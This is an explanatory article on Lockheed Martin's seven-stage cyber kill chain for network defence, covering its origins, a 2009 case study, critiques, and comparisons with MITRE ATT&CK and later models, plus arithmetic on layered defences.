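# The cyber kill chain: Lockheed Martin's stage model of intrusions

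## What is the cyber kill chain, and how are defenders meant to use it?

The cyber kill chain is a model of intrusions, in which an outsider tries to get into a computer network and act there without permission. It divides an intrusion into seven stages, from the attacker's first research on the target to the theft or damage at the end, and pairs each stage with measures a defender can take. Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin set it out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. Within a few years it had spread well beyond the company. Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee applied it to a large theft of customer data in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) and described it as widely used in government and business. Lockheed Martin still promotes it,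 now as a registered trademark, in *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*.

### The problem

In the 2000s, most organisations defended their networks by patching software flaws and running antivirus programs, and an incident response team cleaned up after anything that got through. This worked reasonably well against viruses and worms, which spread by themselves. But Hutchins and colleagues thought organisations were wrong to assume that the response should begin after the break-in and that the break-in happened because of a fixable flaw.

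It did much worse against what the US military had begun to call the advanced persistent threat (APT), a well-resourced attacker, often a state, who repeatedly tries to enter the same targets. These attackers work by hand and choose their victims. In the summer of 2005, British and American government bulletins described emails, tailored to their recipients, that had planted data-stealing software over a long period. Firewalls and antivirus had not stopped them. Some APTs also had zero-day exploits. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw in software to make it do what the attacker wants. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

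Cloppert had made the same complaint in a series of posts for SANS, a security training organisation. He wrote in the introduction to the series, *Security Intelligence*, that patching, antivirus and user education are necessary but not enough against attackers who know their target well and keep trying after they fail. He expected some break-ins even at well-run organisations, and wanted defenders to hinder attackers and notice attacks sooner.

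The common view at the time was more pessimistic. In *Kill chain models*, the security columnist Rick Howard (2022) recalls a widespread belief that defenders had to be right every time because an attacker had to be lucky only once. The usual answer was defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that an attack doesn't succeed just because one layer fails. In practice, Howard recalls, people kept adding tools until the money ran out, with little thought for how an attacker worked from beginning to end.

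### Where the name comes from

"Kill chain" is a targeting term from the US Air Force. In October 1996 its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the surface of the Earth. The service later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The full sequence is to find a target, fix its location, follow its movements, choose a weapon, strike, and check the effect. According to the magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), the Air Force wanted to hit mobile targets in under ten minutes and looked for ways to shorten each stage and the handovers between them.

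Hutchins and colleagues borrowed a different property of the sequence, its fragility. They call the process a chain because a deficiency at any point interrupts all of it. An air force therefore has reason to repair weak links in its own chain, while a network defender faces an attacker's chain and can hope to break a link.

Sources date the paper differently. Howard puts its release in 2010, but it was formally published in 2011, when Hutchins and colleagues presented it at a conference in Washington on 17 and 18 March. It is listed at page 113 of Armistead's *6th International Conference on Information Warfare and Security* (2011), and also appeared that year in the first volume of *Leading Issues in Information Warfare & Security Research*. Cloppert had already described a "cyber kill chain" in the second instalment of SANS's *Security Intelligence*, a post that the research firm Securosis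 dates to 2009 in *Network-based Threat Intelligence*. That version had six stages, with no separate stage for installation, and its last stage covered only data theft.

### The seven stages

In Lockheed Martin's model, every intrusion requires an attacker to get something harmful past a trusted boundary, establish a presence inside, and act from there. The seven stages divide this process into smaller steps. Their definitions lean towards the attacks Lockheed Martin was seeing, most of which arrived as documents attached to emails.

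During *reconnaissance*, the attacker chooses and studies a target. The attacker uses conference proceedings, mailing lists and the target's own website to learn who works there, whom they know and what technology they use. Defenders see little of this, because it usually looks like ordinary browsing. Website statistics sometimes reveal it, and Cloppert valued the rare cases in which an odd visit to a site matched a later hostile email. The Senate staff suggested that the retailer Target publish less about its suppliers.

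In *weaponization*, the attacker combines an exploit with a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a machine, and packs both into a file that looks harmless, such as a PDF. Defenders can't see this happen, but an analyst can take apart a captured file to see how it was built. Cloppert compares this to the way an expert could tell a Soviet warhead from an American one by the wiring to the detonator. Attackers tend to build their files in similar ways from one attempt to the next, so defenders can use network sensors to look for those patterns.

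*Delivery* brings the file into the target's environment. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident response team saw APTs deliver files most often by email attachment, website and USB stick. At this stage, a wary employee can report the message, a filter can block the website, and a scanner can strip out the attachment.

In the *exploitation* stage, the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. Usually it takes advantage of a flaw in an application or the operating system, but sometimes the attacker persuades a person to open something. Cloppert called this the pivotal stage, since unauthorized code is now on the machine and traditional incident response begins. If a patch for the flaw exists, applying it blocks the exploit completely.

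During *installation*, the attacker puts a trojan or backdoor on the machine to gain lasting access. Antivirus or monitoring software on the machine may detect the new program. Administrators can also confine software to an isolated part of the system or, as the Senate staff recommended, allow only approved programs to run.

Next the compromised machine contacts a server on the internet, which opens a channel for *command and control*. The attacker now has what the Lockheed Martin paper calls "hands on the keyboard" inside the network. APT malware in particular needs a person to direct it. Cloppert noticed that some groups responded to these connections so promptly that they seemed to work in shifts. Defenders can look for the outgoing traffic and cut it off.

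The attacker achieves the goal of the intrusion only at the last stage, *actions on objectives*. Most often the goal is to steal data, which the attacker collects, encrypts and copies out. It can also be to alter data, disrupt a system, or move laterally, using the first machine as a stepping stone to others inside the network. Defenders may still be able to detect the intrusion at this stage. In mid-2011 an intruder entered Lockheed Martin's own network with a business partner's valid credentials. "We almost missed it," Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, recalled in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The company noticed because the supposed partner was pulling out data, in stages, that was unrelated to that person's work. Adegbite said the company lost no information.

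The stages are numbered, and according to the 2011 paper an attacker must pass through each in turn. In an earlier post, Cloppert allowed for some stages to run in parallel and for the early ones to change places. To him, what mattered was how far the attacker had got. Later models have more stages.

### Indicators

Defenders recognise an attacker by what the attacker leaves behind. Hutchins and colleagues define an *indicator* as any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion, and sort indicators into three types.

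An *atomic* indicator, such as an internet address or an email address, loses its meaning if it is split into smaller parts. Analysts derive a *computed* indicator from incident data. The most common is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if the file changes. A *behavioural* indicator combines other indicators to describe how an attacker works. Cloppert's lightly disguised example is an attacker who relays email through a particular country, sends the sales staff documents about their upcoming benefits enrolment, and plants backdoors that contact one known address.

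Indicators differ a good deal in how long they stay useful. An attacker can replace a forged sender's address with no effort. Replacing a misconfigured mail server that relays anyone's messages, and that no other attacker has found, takes some effort, so a defender who knows about it can use it to detect the attacker for longer. Cloppert called this pushing detection "closer" to the adversary. He also warned that an atomic indicator may point to an innocent party, since attackers often work from other people's legitimate machines. He advised analysts to check such an indicator against past traffic before relying on it.

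One indicator can also lead to others. An analyst finds one, sets the sensors to look for it, and catches more hostile activity, which contains further indicators. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* presents this as a cycle and warns that a bad indicator will lead analysts to the wrong attacker or to harmless activity.

### The matrix of defences

The paper turns the stages into a plan using a table. The rows are the seven stages, and the columns are six courses of action from US military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In each cell, the defender lists whatever the organisation has that would perform that action at that stage.

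In the exploitation row, software that monitors the machine can *detect* an exploit, a patch can *deny* it, and data execution prevention, which stops code from running in memory meant for data, can *disrupt* it once it has started. The command and control row has the most entries. Sensors can detect the traffic, a firewall can deny it, and a prevention system can disrupt it. A "tarpit" *degrades* the channel by making the connection very slow, and defenders can *deceive* the malware by answering its request for the attacker's server with a different address. The "destroy" column is empty for every stage.

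An organisation can use gaps in the other columns to decide where to spend money. The gaps matter because Lockheed Martin's paper equates completeness with resilience. A product that promises protection against zero-days covers only one row, and the paper describes the industry's fixation on that row as short-sighted, since the exploit is only one part of a longer process. An attacker who combines a new exploit with a previously used backdoor gains nothing if the defender is ready for the backdoor.

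The same layout lets defenders measure how well their defences perform. In the paper's example, one campaign makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a zero-day exploit in what they caught. In March the attacker reuses that exploit with new packaging and new delivery infrastructure, and gets past the defences that worked in December, though at least one other defence stops the attack. By June the defenders have detections and blocks at every stage from weaponization to command and control. A plain count would show three failed attacks, but the stage-by-stage record shows that the March attack came much closer to succeeding than the June one.

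Adegbite described this approach as a multimillion-dollar investment and thought it made sense only for organisations that APTs were likely to attack.

### Analysis in two directions

Defenders rarely catch an intrusion at its beginning. Suppose a sensor detects a compromised machine contacting its control server. The analyst can assume that every earlier stage succeeded, and has to work backwards to find out what the attacker installed, which flaw let it in, how the file arrived, and why it went to that employee. This process is called *reconstruction*. The Lockheed Martin paper argues that a team that cannot work out how an attack was delivered cannot hope to stop the next delivery. In a follow-up post for SANS, Cloppert went further and called the inability to reconstruct an intrusion an organisational failure.

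*Synthesis* works in the other direction, from a blocked attack to the steps that would have followed. Busy teams are more likely to skip it because blocking the attack already looks like a success. When a filter stops a hostile email, Hutchins and colleagues want someone to open the attachment under safe conditions and find out what it would have done next. It may contain an unfamiliar exploit, or a backdoor that contacts a server nobody has listed as hostile. If the same attacker later gets past the filter, those details may be the only clues the defender has. Defenders can also search old records for the server's address, which can reveal an earlier attack that succeeded without anyone noticing.

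### March 2009

The paper's case study is three emails that reached Lockheed Martin in one month. Each carried a document that would have installed a backdoor.

The email of 3 March went to five people who had all received similar messages before. It appeared to come from a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, and concerned nominations to its committees. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March. The file hid two trivially encrypted items: a program to install the backdoor and a harmless PDF to show the reader in the meantime. The harmless PDF was an exact copy of a form on the institute's website, which gave the analysts a clue to the attacker's reconnaissance. They also analyzed the rest of the attachment and recorded the encryption method, the installer, the backdoor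 and the address of the control server.

A second email came the next day, on a different subject and to different people. The defenders blocked it because it shared many features with the first. They also added its one important new feature to their list, the internet address from which the attacker had logged in to the webmail service. The email of 23 March looked like the work of a different attacker.

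| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | first account | same account | new account |
| Recipients | five people | different list | new list |
| Lure | committee nominations | missile defence conference | celebrities without makeup |
| Address used to reach webmail | first address | second address | second address again |
| Exploit | known PDF flaw, no patch yet | same | PowerPoint zero-day |
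| Encryption of hidden files | simple method | same method and key | same method, new key |
| Installer and backdoor | first seen | identical | identical |
| Control server | first seen | same | same |

Microsoft did not know about the PowerPoint flaw when the email arrived. It acknowledged the problem ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May, so an organisation that relied on patching would have been open to this exploit for seven weeks. Lockheed Martin's team stopped the email at delivery without needing to recognise the exploit. Hutchins and colleagues credit what they call a minimal overlap with the earlier attempts, but do not specify which indicator led to the detection. Of the delivery details they list, only the webmail login address was a repeat, and the team had learned it from an attack it had already blocked. The team also knew the backdoor and its control server, so it could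 have recognised them if the message had got through.

A team that waited for a compromise would have had only the later stages to learn from, so attackers could have evaded it by changing just their installer and backdoor. The team might also have lost track of an infected laptop that had left the building.

### From intrusions to campaigns

Once analysts have laid out several intrusions by stage, they can compare them. The Lockheed Martin paper calls the indicators that keep recurring *key indicators*, and a group of intrusions that share them a *campaign*. In his follow-up post for SANS, Cloppert gave no rule of thumb or fixed threshold for when linked attempts become a campaign, but his team had found it a good sign of one when three or more attempts shared features that were fairly unusual, hard for the attacker to change, and spread over more than one stage. The March emails fit that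 pattern well. The test is whether the indicators predict the next attack. Some campaigns kept the same delivery and control servers for years, while others changed their servers but went on choosing victims and packaging files in the same way, so a profile goes out of date if nobody updates it.

Campaign analysis may not reveal who the attacker is. Cloppert compared it to watching a shadow long enough to recognise it in a crowd by the way it moves, without ever being sure whose it is. For defence, it is enough to know how the attacker works and what they are after, because that shows which people and technologies need protection first.

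The paper's central claim depends on this kind of repetition. An attacker has to complete every stage to reach the objective, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary." A persistent attacker will try again, but rebuilding everything each time is impractical, so some tools or servers will reappear. A defender who has kept records can use them to recognize the new attempt. If defenders add countermeasures faster than attackers change their methods, each further attempt requires more resources from the attacker. Hutchins and colleagues conclude, contrary to what they call conventional wisdom, that such aggressors "have no inherent advantage over defenders."

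## Do real intrusions follow the seven stages?

One defence can be relied on to stop an intrusion only if every attacker has to complete all seven stages, as Hutchins and colleagues claim. The March 2009 emails fit the seven stages closely, but they were three attempts against one company. Critics have since pointed to classes of intrusion that fit them less well.

### Stages the defender cannot see

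Defenders see little or nothing of the first two stages, in which the attacker prepares. Nobody at Lockheed Martin saw the attacker choose the recipients of the March emails or prepare the PDF. But the company's team blocked two of those emails at the third stage, delivery. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, is therefore too pessimistic in saying that defenders first notice an attack at the fourth stage, exploitation.

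The best reply is that analysts can reconstruct some of the preparation from traces in whatever the attacker delivers. This is a good way to learn about an attacker who will return. It helps less with the intrusion in progress, because analysts learn about the preparation only once the attack reaches them. It also doesn't work when an attacker logs in with a stolen password, because there is no delivered file to analyze.

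Reconstruction also assumes that every earlier stage took place. If attackers sometimes skip stages, an analyst who works backwards may spend days looking for an exploit that never existed.

### Insiders, stolen passwords and cloud accounts

Malone's *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency* collects other practitioners' complaints about the model's focus on malware that crosses a trusted boundary. In a 2013 talk on insider threats at the FBI, Patrick Reidy called the model excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats." In 2014, Giora Engel wrote that the model reinforces "old-school, perimeter-focused, malware-prevention thinking."

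The insider half of the complaint is easier to answer, because the model was designed for outsiders and an employee who steals files is already inside the boundary. The 2011 paper cites separate stage models for insiders among its related work, which suggests that the kill chain was not meant to cover them. Ferazza (2022), in *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model*, reproduces a variant that the FBI and the US Department of Justice made for insider cases.

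Stolen passwords are harder to set aside, because an outsider who uses one, like Lockheed Martin's intruder of 2011, is the kind of attacker the model is meant to describe. The model's definition of exploitation includes exploiting people, so tricking someone out of a password can count as delivery followed by exploitation. That covers some cases, but not an attacker who then uses the password to open a cloud mailbox in an ordinary browser, reads the mail and leaves. This attacker has compromised no machine, installed nothing and needs no command and control channel. An analyst can keep the seven headings and leave installation and command and control blank, but then the attacker did not have to pass through every stage.

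### The crowded last stage

The first six stages give the attacker a working connection to one machine. The seventh, actions on objectives, covers everything after that, including moving through the network, finding the valuable data and removing it. Ferazza, summarising the critics, notes that the first six stages take relatively little time, while an advanced attacker may remain in the seventh for up to five years.

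Malone, who simulated attacks for a living, tried to fill the gap with an expanded model, which keeps Lockheed Martin's chain for breaching the perimeter and adds two more. In the *internal* chain, the attacker explores the network, exploits weaknesses inside it, gains higher privileges and moves to restricted zones. A *target manipulation* chain follows if the goal is to interfere with a specialised system, such as one that queues bank transfers. The attacker has to study the system, get into it, build malware for it, install the malware and choose when to activate it.

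Malone estimates how long each step takes. Exploring the network takes one to two weeks or more, while lateral movement takes four hours. Studying the target system can take from a week to three months, and building the malware for it can take just as long. Together, the steps take between about three and a half weeks and more than six months, yet the original model puts them all in one row. The slides give no data to support these practitioner's estimates, but even if they were far off, the seventh stage would still be much longer than the model's layout suggests.

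Lockheed Martin's model concentrates on the early stages of an intrusion because the company wanted defenders to act earlier. Its paper criticised a rival "exploitation life cycle" from the security company Mandiant for covering only what happens after the compromise. The early focus is defensible as a plan for where to put effort in 2011, but it leaves a defender who has failed at the first six stages with very little guidance. Malone's additions reuse many of the original names, such as reconnaissance, exploitation and installation, so the idea of a chain still applies inside the network, even if a single chain doesn't cover everything that happens there.

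### Skipping, repeating and changing the order

Microsoft tells its customers that attackers "don't always follow every stage". Ferazza reports a common complaint that the model is too rigid for APTs that move from machine to machine, since each move can involve exploring and breaking in again. Malone offers two other shapes for an attack, a spiral and a tree. In the tree, several branches end in failure before one reaches the objective.

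Some of the order holds. An attacker cannot copy data out of a network before gaining some access to it, or direct malware that isn't there yet. Cloppert allowed early on for stages to overlap or change places, and on this loose reading, the model lists dependencies that usually hold. Those dependencies don't imply the stronger claim that all seven stages happen in every intrusion.

### MITRE ATT&CK

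The best-known alternative, ATT&CK, does not arrange an intrusion in a fixed sequence. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, created it to describe what attackers do once they are inside a network. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to the Fort Meade Experiment, which MITRE had set up in 2010 on a live section of its own corporate network. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already got in. One team imitated known APTs while another hunted for it in data from many sensors, and the researchers judged success mainly by how well the hunters detected behaviour that real attackers had shown. Both teams needed a common list of that behaviour. The first version of ATT&CK, for Windows networks, dates from September 2013, and MITRE published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

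MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a *tactic* as the attacker's immediate goal, or the "why" of an action. A *technique* is a way of reaching that goal, and a *procedure* is the specific way someone carries out the technique. For example, lateral movement is a tactic, and logging in to another machine through a remote access service is one technique for it. That technique has a sub-technique for each kind of service, and a procedure is how a particular group used one of these sub-techniques with particular tools.

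The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces version 20 of ATT&CK. Its main branch, which covers business networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The tactics are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Roughly ten of them cover activity that Lockheed Martin's model either leaves out or puts in its last stage.

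MITRE calls the tactics unordered, even though the list looks like a sequence. An attacker's goals change during an operation, and some of the tactics may never come up. Strom and colleagues treat tactics as "tags" on techniques, and one technique can have several. Execution, which means running the attacker's code, would not fit a fixed position because attackers do it when they first get in and again on each machine they move to.

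MITRE says "ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain are complementary" because the kill chain describes high-level objectives in order and ATT&CK describes behaviour in finer detail. Strom and colleagues find the kill chain useful for understanding an attacker's overall process but ineffective at showing individual actions, how one action relates to another, or which defences apply to each.

ATT&CK's evidence is also incomplete. MITRE builds it largely from public reports about APTs, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. An entry is good evidence that attackers have used a technique, but readers can infer little from the number of entries about how common the technique is.

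### One operation, described both ways

In 2016 Russian military intelligence, the GRU, stole and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. US prosecutors later described the operation in unusual detail, and *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists its parts. The table sorts some of them by the definitions in the two models, though another analyst might place an entry or two differently.

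| What the GRU did | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Researched victims and their networks | reconnaissance | reconnaissance |
| Leased servers, registered look-alike web addresses, created malware | weaponization, in part | resource development |
| Tricked people by email into giving up passwords | delivery, exploitation | initial access, credential access |
| Entered a server with stolen passwords | no clear stage | initial access |
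| Installed malware on the server | installation | persistence |
| Recorded keystrokes and took screenshots | actions on objectives | credential access, collection |
| Searched files for keywords | actions on objectives | discovery, collection |
| Sent data out through an intermediate server | actions on objectives | exfiltration |
| Deleted logs and files | actions on objectives | stealth or defense impairment |
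| Published the emails through invented personas | actions on objectives, loosely | none |

The kill chain shows that the victims' best early chance to stop the operation was at the deceptive email, before the GRU had any presence on the server. The operation departs from the model because the GRU got in with a password and only then installed its malware. But the GRU also emailed malware to some targets, which fits the seven stages well, so a single operation can follow the model on one route and not on another.

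ATT&CK separates four kinds of activity that the kill chain groups together near the end. This helps defenders, who would look for recorded keystrokes, bulk file searches and deleted logs in different places. But the tactics alone do not show whether the GRU stole the passwords before or after it planted the malware. ATT&CK also has no category for the leak, the most consequential part of the operation.

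### Pols's unified kill chain

In the unified kill chain, Paul Pols tried to combine ATT&CK's detail with an overall direction. He developed it in a 2017 executive master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, and has revised it since. It has 18 stages in three groups. *Initial foothold* covers preparing, getting in and securing control of a first machine. *Network propagation* covers exploring the network, gaining privileges and credentials, and moving to other machines. *Action on objectives* covers collecting and removing data or doing damage. The groups have a rough order, but an attacker can skip stages within them and repeat the middle group many times before reaching anything valuable.

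Pols started from existing models and revised the result against case studies. Some came from the red team at Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, whose members break into clients' networks, with permission, to test them. Others concerned Fancy Bear, also known as APT28, a GRU hacking group that took part in the 2016 operation. Pols found that attackers sometimes skipped stages, repeated them or carried them out in a different order.

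The 2011 paper's claim allows no exceptions, so one well-documented intrusion that skipped a stage is enough to refute it. But a few cases can't show how often intrusions skip a stage, such as whether one in ten or nine in ten skip installation.

The choice of cases limits them further. A BSidesLV conference biography, *Paul Pols*, describes Pols as a technical lead among Fox-IT's ethical hackers, so the red team cases came from his own employer. That gave him details that victims seldom publish. But a red team works to a deadline and an agreed scope, and may skip a stage because the client has excluded it or granted some access in advance. Fancy Bear, meanwhile, is one of the most closely watched groups in the world. Later work has the same problem. In *From Moonlight Maze to Solarwinds*, Hönö (2023) broadened the range to three groups connected to Russia, but chose them partly because there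 was a lot of data about them. The thesis relies on data from the security industry, and Hönö notes the lack of peer-reviewed research.

An 18-stage model is also likely to fit better whatever attackers do, because few intrusions could contradict it if its stages are optional and repeatable. Lockheed Martin's model specifies what must happen, so more intrusions could contradict it, but it gives a defender more information when it is right.

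### An original author's ten stages

Eric Hutchins, the first author of the 2011 paper, later dropped the requirement, at least for a wider class of operations. The Online Operations Kill Chain, which he and Ben Nimmo published in 2023, covers espionage, scams, political influence campaigns, harassment and other abuses handled by Meta's threat intelligence teams. Its ten links are acquiring assets, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets and enabling longevity. Publishing stolen emails, which had no place in ATT&CK, falls under engagement.

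Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins start theirs earlier because operators who want to study people on social media usually need internet addresses, email addresses and accounts first, and will probably disguise them. They accept that many defenders cannot observe these steps. Sharing information could partly address this, since a platform may see an account's technical details while outside researchers may be better at following its behaviour across several sites.

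Nimmo and Hutchins write that "not every operator goes through every phase," and they call the links modular. Their examples partly support this. The 2016 GRU operation has entries under all ten links. PeaceData, a fake news website that the Russian Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, has entries under only seven, and Nimmo and Hutchins found no evidence that it compromised anyone's accounts.

However, the GRU list draws on a US indictment that revealed server rentals, payments and other details that normally stay private, while the PeaceData list draws on what companies, journalists and outside researchers could find out. Some of the blanks in the PeaceData list may be activity that nobody saw. The same doubt applies to any study that finds skipped stages in public reports. Pols's red team cases have an advantage here because the attackers could say what they had done.

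Hutchins's later view doesn't formally retract the earlier one. Nimmo and Hutchins designed their model mainly for operations in which people target people, and scams need malware less than intrusions do. But their model also covers cyber espionage, the subject of the 2011 paper.

### What analysts learn to look for

All of this evidence comes from analysts who had already learned to sort intrusions into stages. Lilly Muller, a researcher in war studies at King's College London, argues that this sorting affects what they find. Muller observed cybersecurity organisations in Norway, the United States and Britain between 2018 and 2020, interviewed practitioners in eight countries, and continued fieldwork until 2023. The head of a European incident response team told Muller that the kill chain was more than a model; it was "a way of thinking."

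Muller argues that the model gives analysts their categories of threat before they have looked at the data. It influences which indicators they search for, how they interpret what they find and what they do next. In one of Muller's examples, an analyst who detects an installation turns to the next expected stage, command and control, and so does not consider other movement within the network. The stage at which analysts find something also affects the motive they attribute to the attacker. What they record then becomes the basis for automated detection, which searches for more of the same.

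If Muller is right, the incident records are a poor test of the model. When an organisation files every incident under the seven stages, its records will show intrusions following those stages, and may omit intrusions that left no evidence matching any of them.

Muller's evidence that the model influences analysts is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The article draws on interviews, observation and a close reading of the method's documents, and Muller accepts that daily practice differs from what is on paper. The article does not compare analysts who use the model with analysts who don't, or count missed intrusions. Muller also found that analysts differ a good deal in the tools they build and the details they think worth recording, which should weaken the model's influence on them.

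Muller thinks a different model would not remove the problem, because ATT&CK and the later kill chains also map an attacker's behaviour to a response. An unordered list like ATT&CK would at least not lead an analyst to go straight from installation to command and control. ATT&CK's categories can still hide differences between the actions they group together, though MITRE has changed them several times. Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK originally counted collecting data as part of exfiltration, until MITRE saw that the two happen at different times and that defenders can detect them in different places. In the April edition of its *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the defense evasion tactic into stealth, which covers hiding from a security system, and defense impairment, which covers breaking one.

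## Does breaking one stage stop the attacker?

The claim that one blocked stage stops an attack depends on three premises:

1. The attacker has to complete every stage.
2. The defender can block at least one stage.
3. A blocked attacker cannot cheaply go round the block or try again.

Pols found that attackers sometimes skip stages, but the argument still holds if it doesn't require them to complete all seven. Every route an attacker can take has some necessary steps, and blocking one of those is enough. The defender has to pick a step that this attacker needs, since blocking installation does nothing to stop an outsider who reads a mailbox with a stolen password. The assumption that a blocked attacker won't find another route or try again is harder to defend, because persistent attackers do both.

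### Who has to be right every time?

Lockheed Martin's security chief, Chandra McMahon, said in IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011) that the attacker "has to be correct every step of the way." This reverses the saying Howard recalls, that the attacker has to be lucky only once.

The security trainer Richard Bejtlich (2009) had already compared the two views in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. The defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the whole organisation. The intruder's dilemma is that the defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start responding.

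Both claims can be true, because one is about the number of attempts and the other is about the steps within an attempt. An attacker with thousands of employees to email and no limit on attempts needs only one attempt to work. But several steps in that attempt have to work, and each can fail or give the attacker away. How much this helps the defender depends on how many steps remain after the attacker compromises the first machine. Bejtlich conceded that in most networks a foothold quickly leads to the rest, but pointed out that an intruder who spreads to more machines leaves more evidence to find.

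TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) accepts that intrusions are harder to detect when they are short and remove little data, but counts both conditions as good for the defence. That is reasonable for espionage that needs months of access, though it is little help to a victim whose attacker wants one small file.

### The arithmetic

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to test. If the stages are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage:

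P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If an attacker has a 0.8 chance of passing each of seven stages, the probability P of passing all seven is about 0.21. If the defender cuts the chance at one stage to 0.1, P falls to about 0.026. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Over ten attempts, this is about 0.90 without the added defense and 0.23 with it.

The table adds two complications. In one, the attacker has a second way through the blocked stage that works half the time, which raises the chance of getting through that stage from 0.1 to 0.55. In the other, the defender learns enough from each failed attempt to halve the chance that the next one succeeds.

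| Invented case | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven stages at 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
| One stage cut to 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| One stage cut, but with a way round | 0.14 | 0.79 | over 0.99 |
| No stage cut, but the defender learns | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One stage cut, and the defender learns | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A single strong block helps a lot against one attempt but much less against a hundred. Even a mediocre way around the block removes most of its benefit. Learning from earlier attempts doesn't help against the first one, but it is the only measure in the table that holds off an attacker who never gives up.

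Hutchins and colleagues assume that defenders learn, and use the March 2009 emails as their example. But they write that APTs adjust their operations after each success or failure. If the attacker adapts faster than the defender, the attacker's chance of success may rise with each attempt. The defender also can't learn from a failed attempt without noticing it.

Real stages and attempts are not independent either. An attacker who is good at one stage is probably good at the others, so multiplying average success rates understates a skilled attacker's chance of completing the chain. Repeated attempts by the same attacker on the same target tend to fail for the same reasons, so the ten-attempt figures are too high.

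In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021), Outkin, Schulz and colleagues did a similar calculation with less arbitrary numbers. They modelled a nine-step attack on an electricity grid in which detection sends the attacker back to an earlier step or the beginning. With transition rates based on available data and expert opinion, the attacker had only about a 4% chance of getting through undetected on the first try, but usually succeeded in the end. Making a single step harder generally had little effect on the share of time the attacker spent in the final "ready" position, able to strike. The defender in this model doesn't learn, so the result fits the block-only row of the table.

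Outkin and colleagues also took detection rates from MITRE's tests of twelve companies' monitoring products against an imitation of a known APT. Against one variant of the attack, the most capable defender had chances of 58%, 8%, 17%, 17% and 25% of detecting the attacker at the five steps before the last. Against another, the chances were 75%, 50%, 17%, 8% and 42%. Multiplying the attacker's chances of escaping detection at each step gives about 20% for the first variant and 6% for the second, which match the results they report for an attacker who succeeds without interruption.

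Outkin and colleagues conclude that spreading effort well may matter more than making one step much harder, since the defender did worse against the first variant despite a better chance of detection at the last step. The comparison can't settle this, because they measured how often the attacker reached the last step, and detection at that step came too late to count. The results do show how several moderate chances of detection add up, even when no single step is secure.

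### What defence in depth requires

The usual argument for defence in depth relies on the same multiplication. Two layers that each let through 10% of attacks together let through 1% if they fail independently. If they fail for the same reason, any attack that passes one also passes the other, so together they still let through 10%.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a paper on protecting AI language models from misuse, gives the general formula for two layers:

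joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint failure rate of 5.5%. The second layer still helps, but the pair lets through more than five times as many attacks as it would if the failures were independent. *Defense in Depth* (2019) expresses the same idea with a dependence factor, which can also fall below one if one defence makes another less likely to fail.

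Filling every row of Lockheed Martin's table of defences doesn't guarantee independent layers. If an email filter at delivery and an antivirus program at installation rely on the same list of known malware, both will miss malware that isn't on it. An attacker with a valid stolen password can pass every layer that relies on the login. Defenders need layers that fail for different reasons, and they can check this only by looking at which attacks each layer misses.

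In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo proposed a way to calculate how much each security product adds to the others. They linked the email, network traffic and program file from the same attack so that they could compare products that look at different kinds of evidence. According to *Towards Practical Measures of Security*, tests of more than 40 products by this method found that some layers were redundant and others complementary. The tests covered only untargeted spam that led to infected web pages, so the products might overlap more against an APT that checks its tools against common products beforehand.

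### Blocking, detecting and responding

A block stops a step by itself, but detection stops an intrusion only if somebody responds in time. In his intruder's dilemma, Bejtlich claims only that the defender can start a response. If sensors detect 90% of intrusions and the defenders respond in time to 20% of those, they stop 18% of intrusions.

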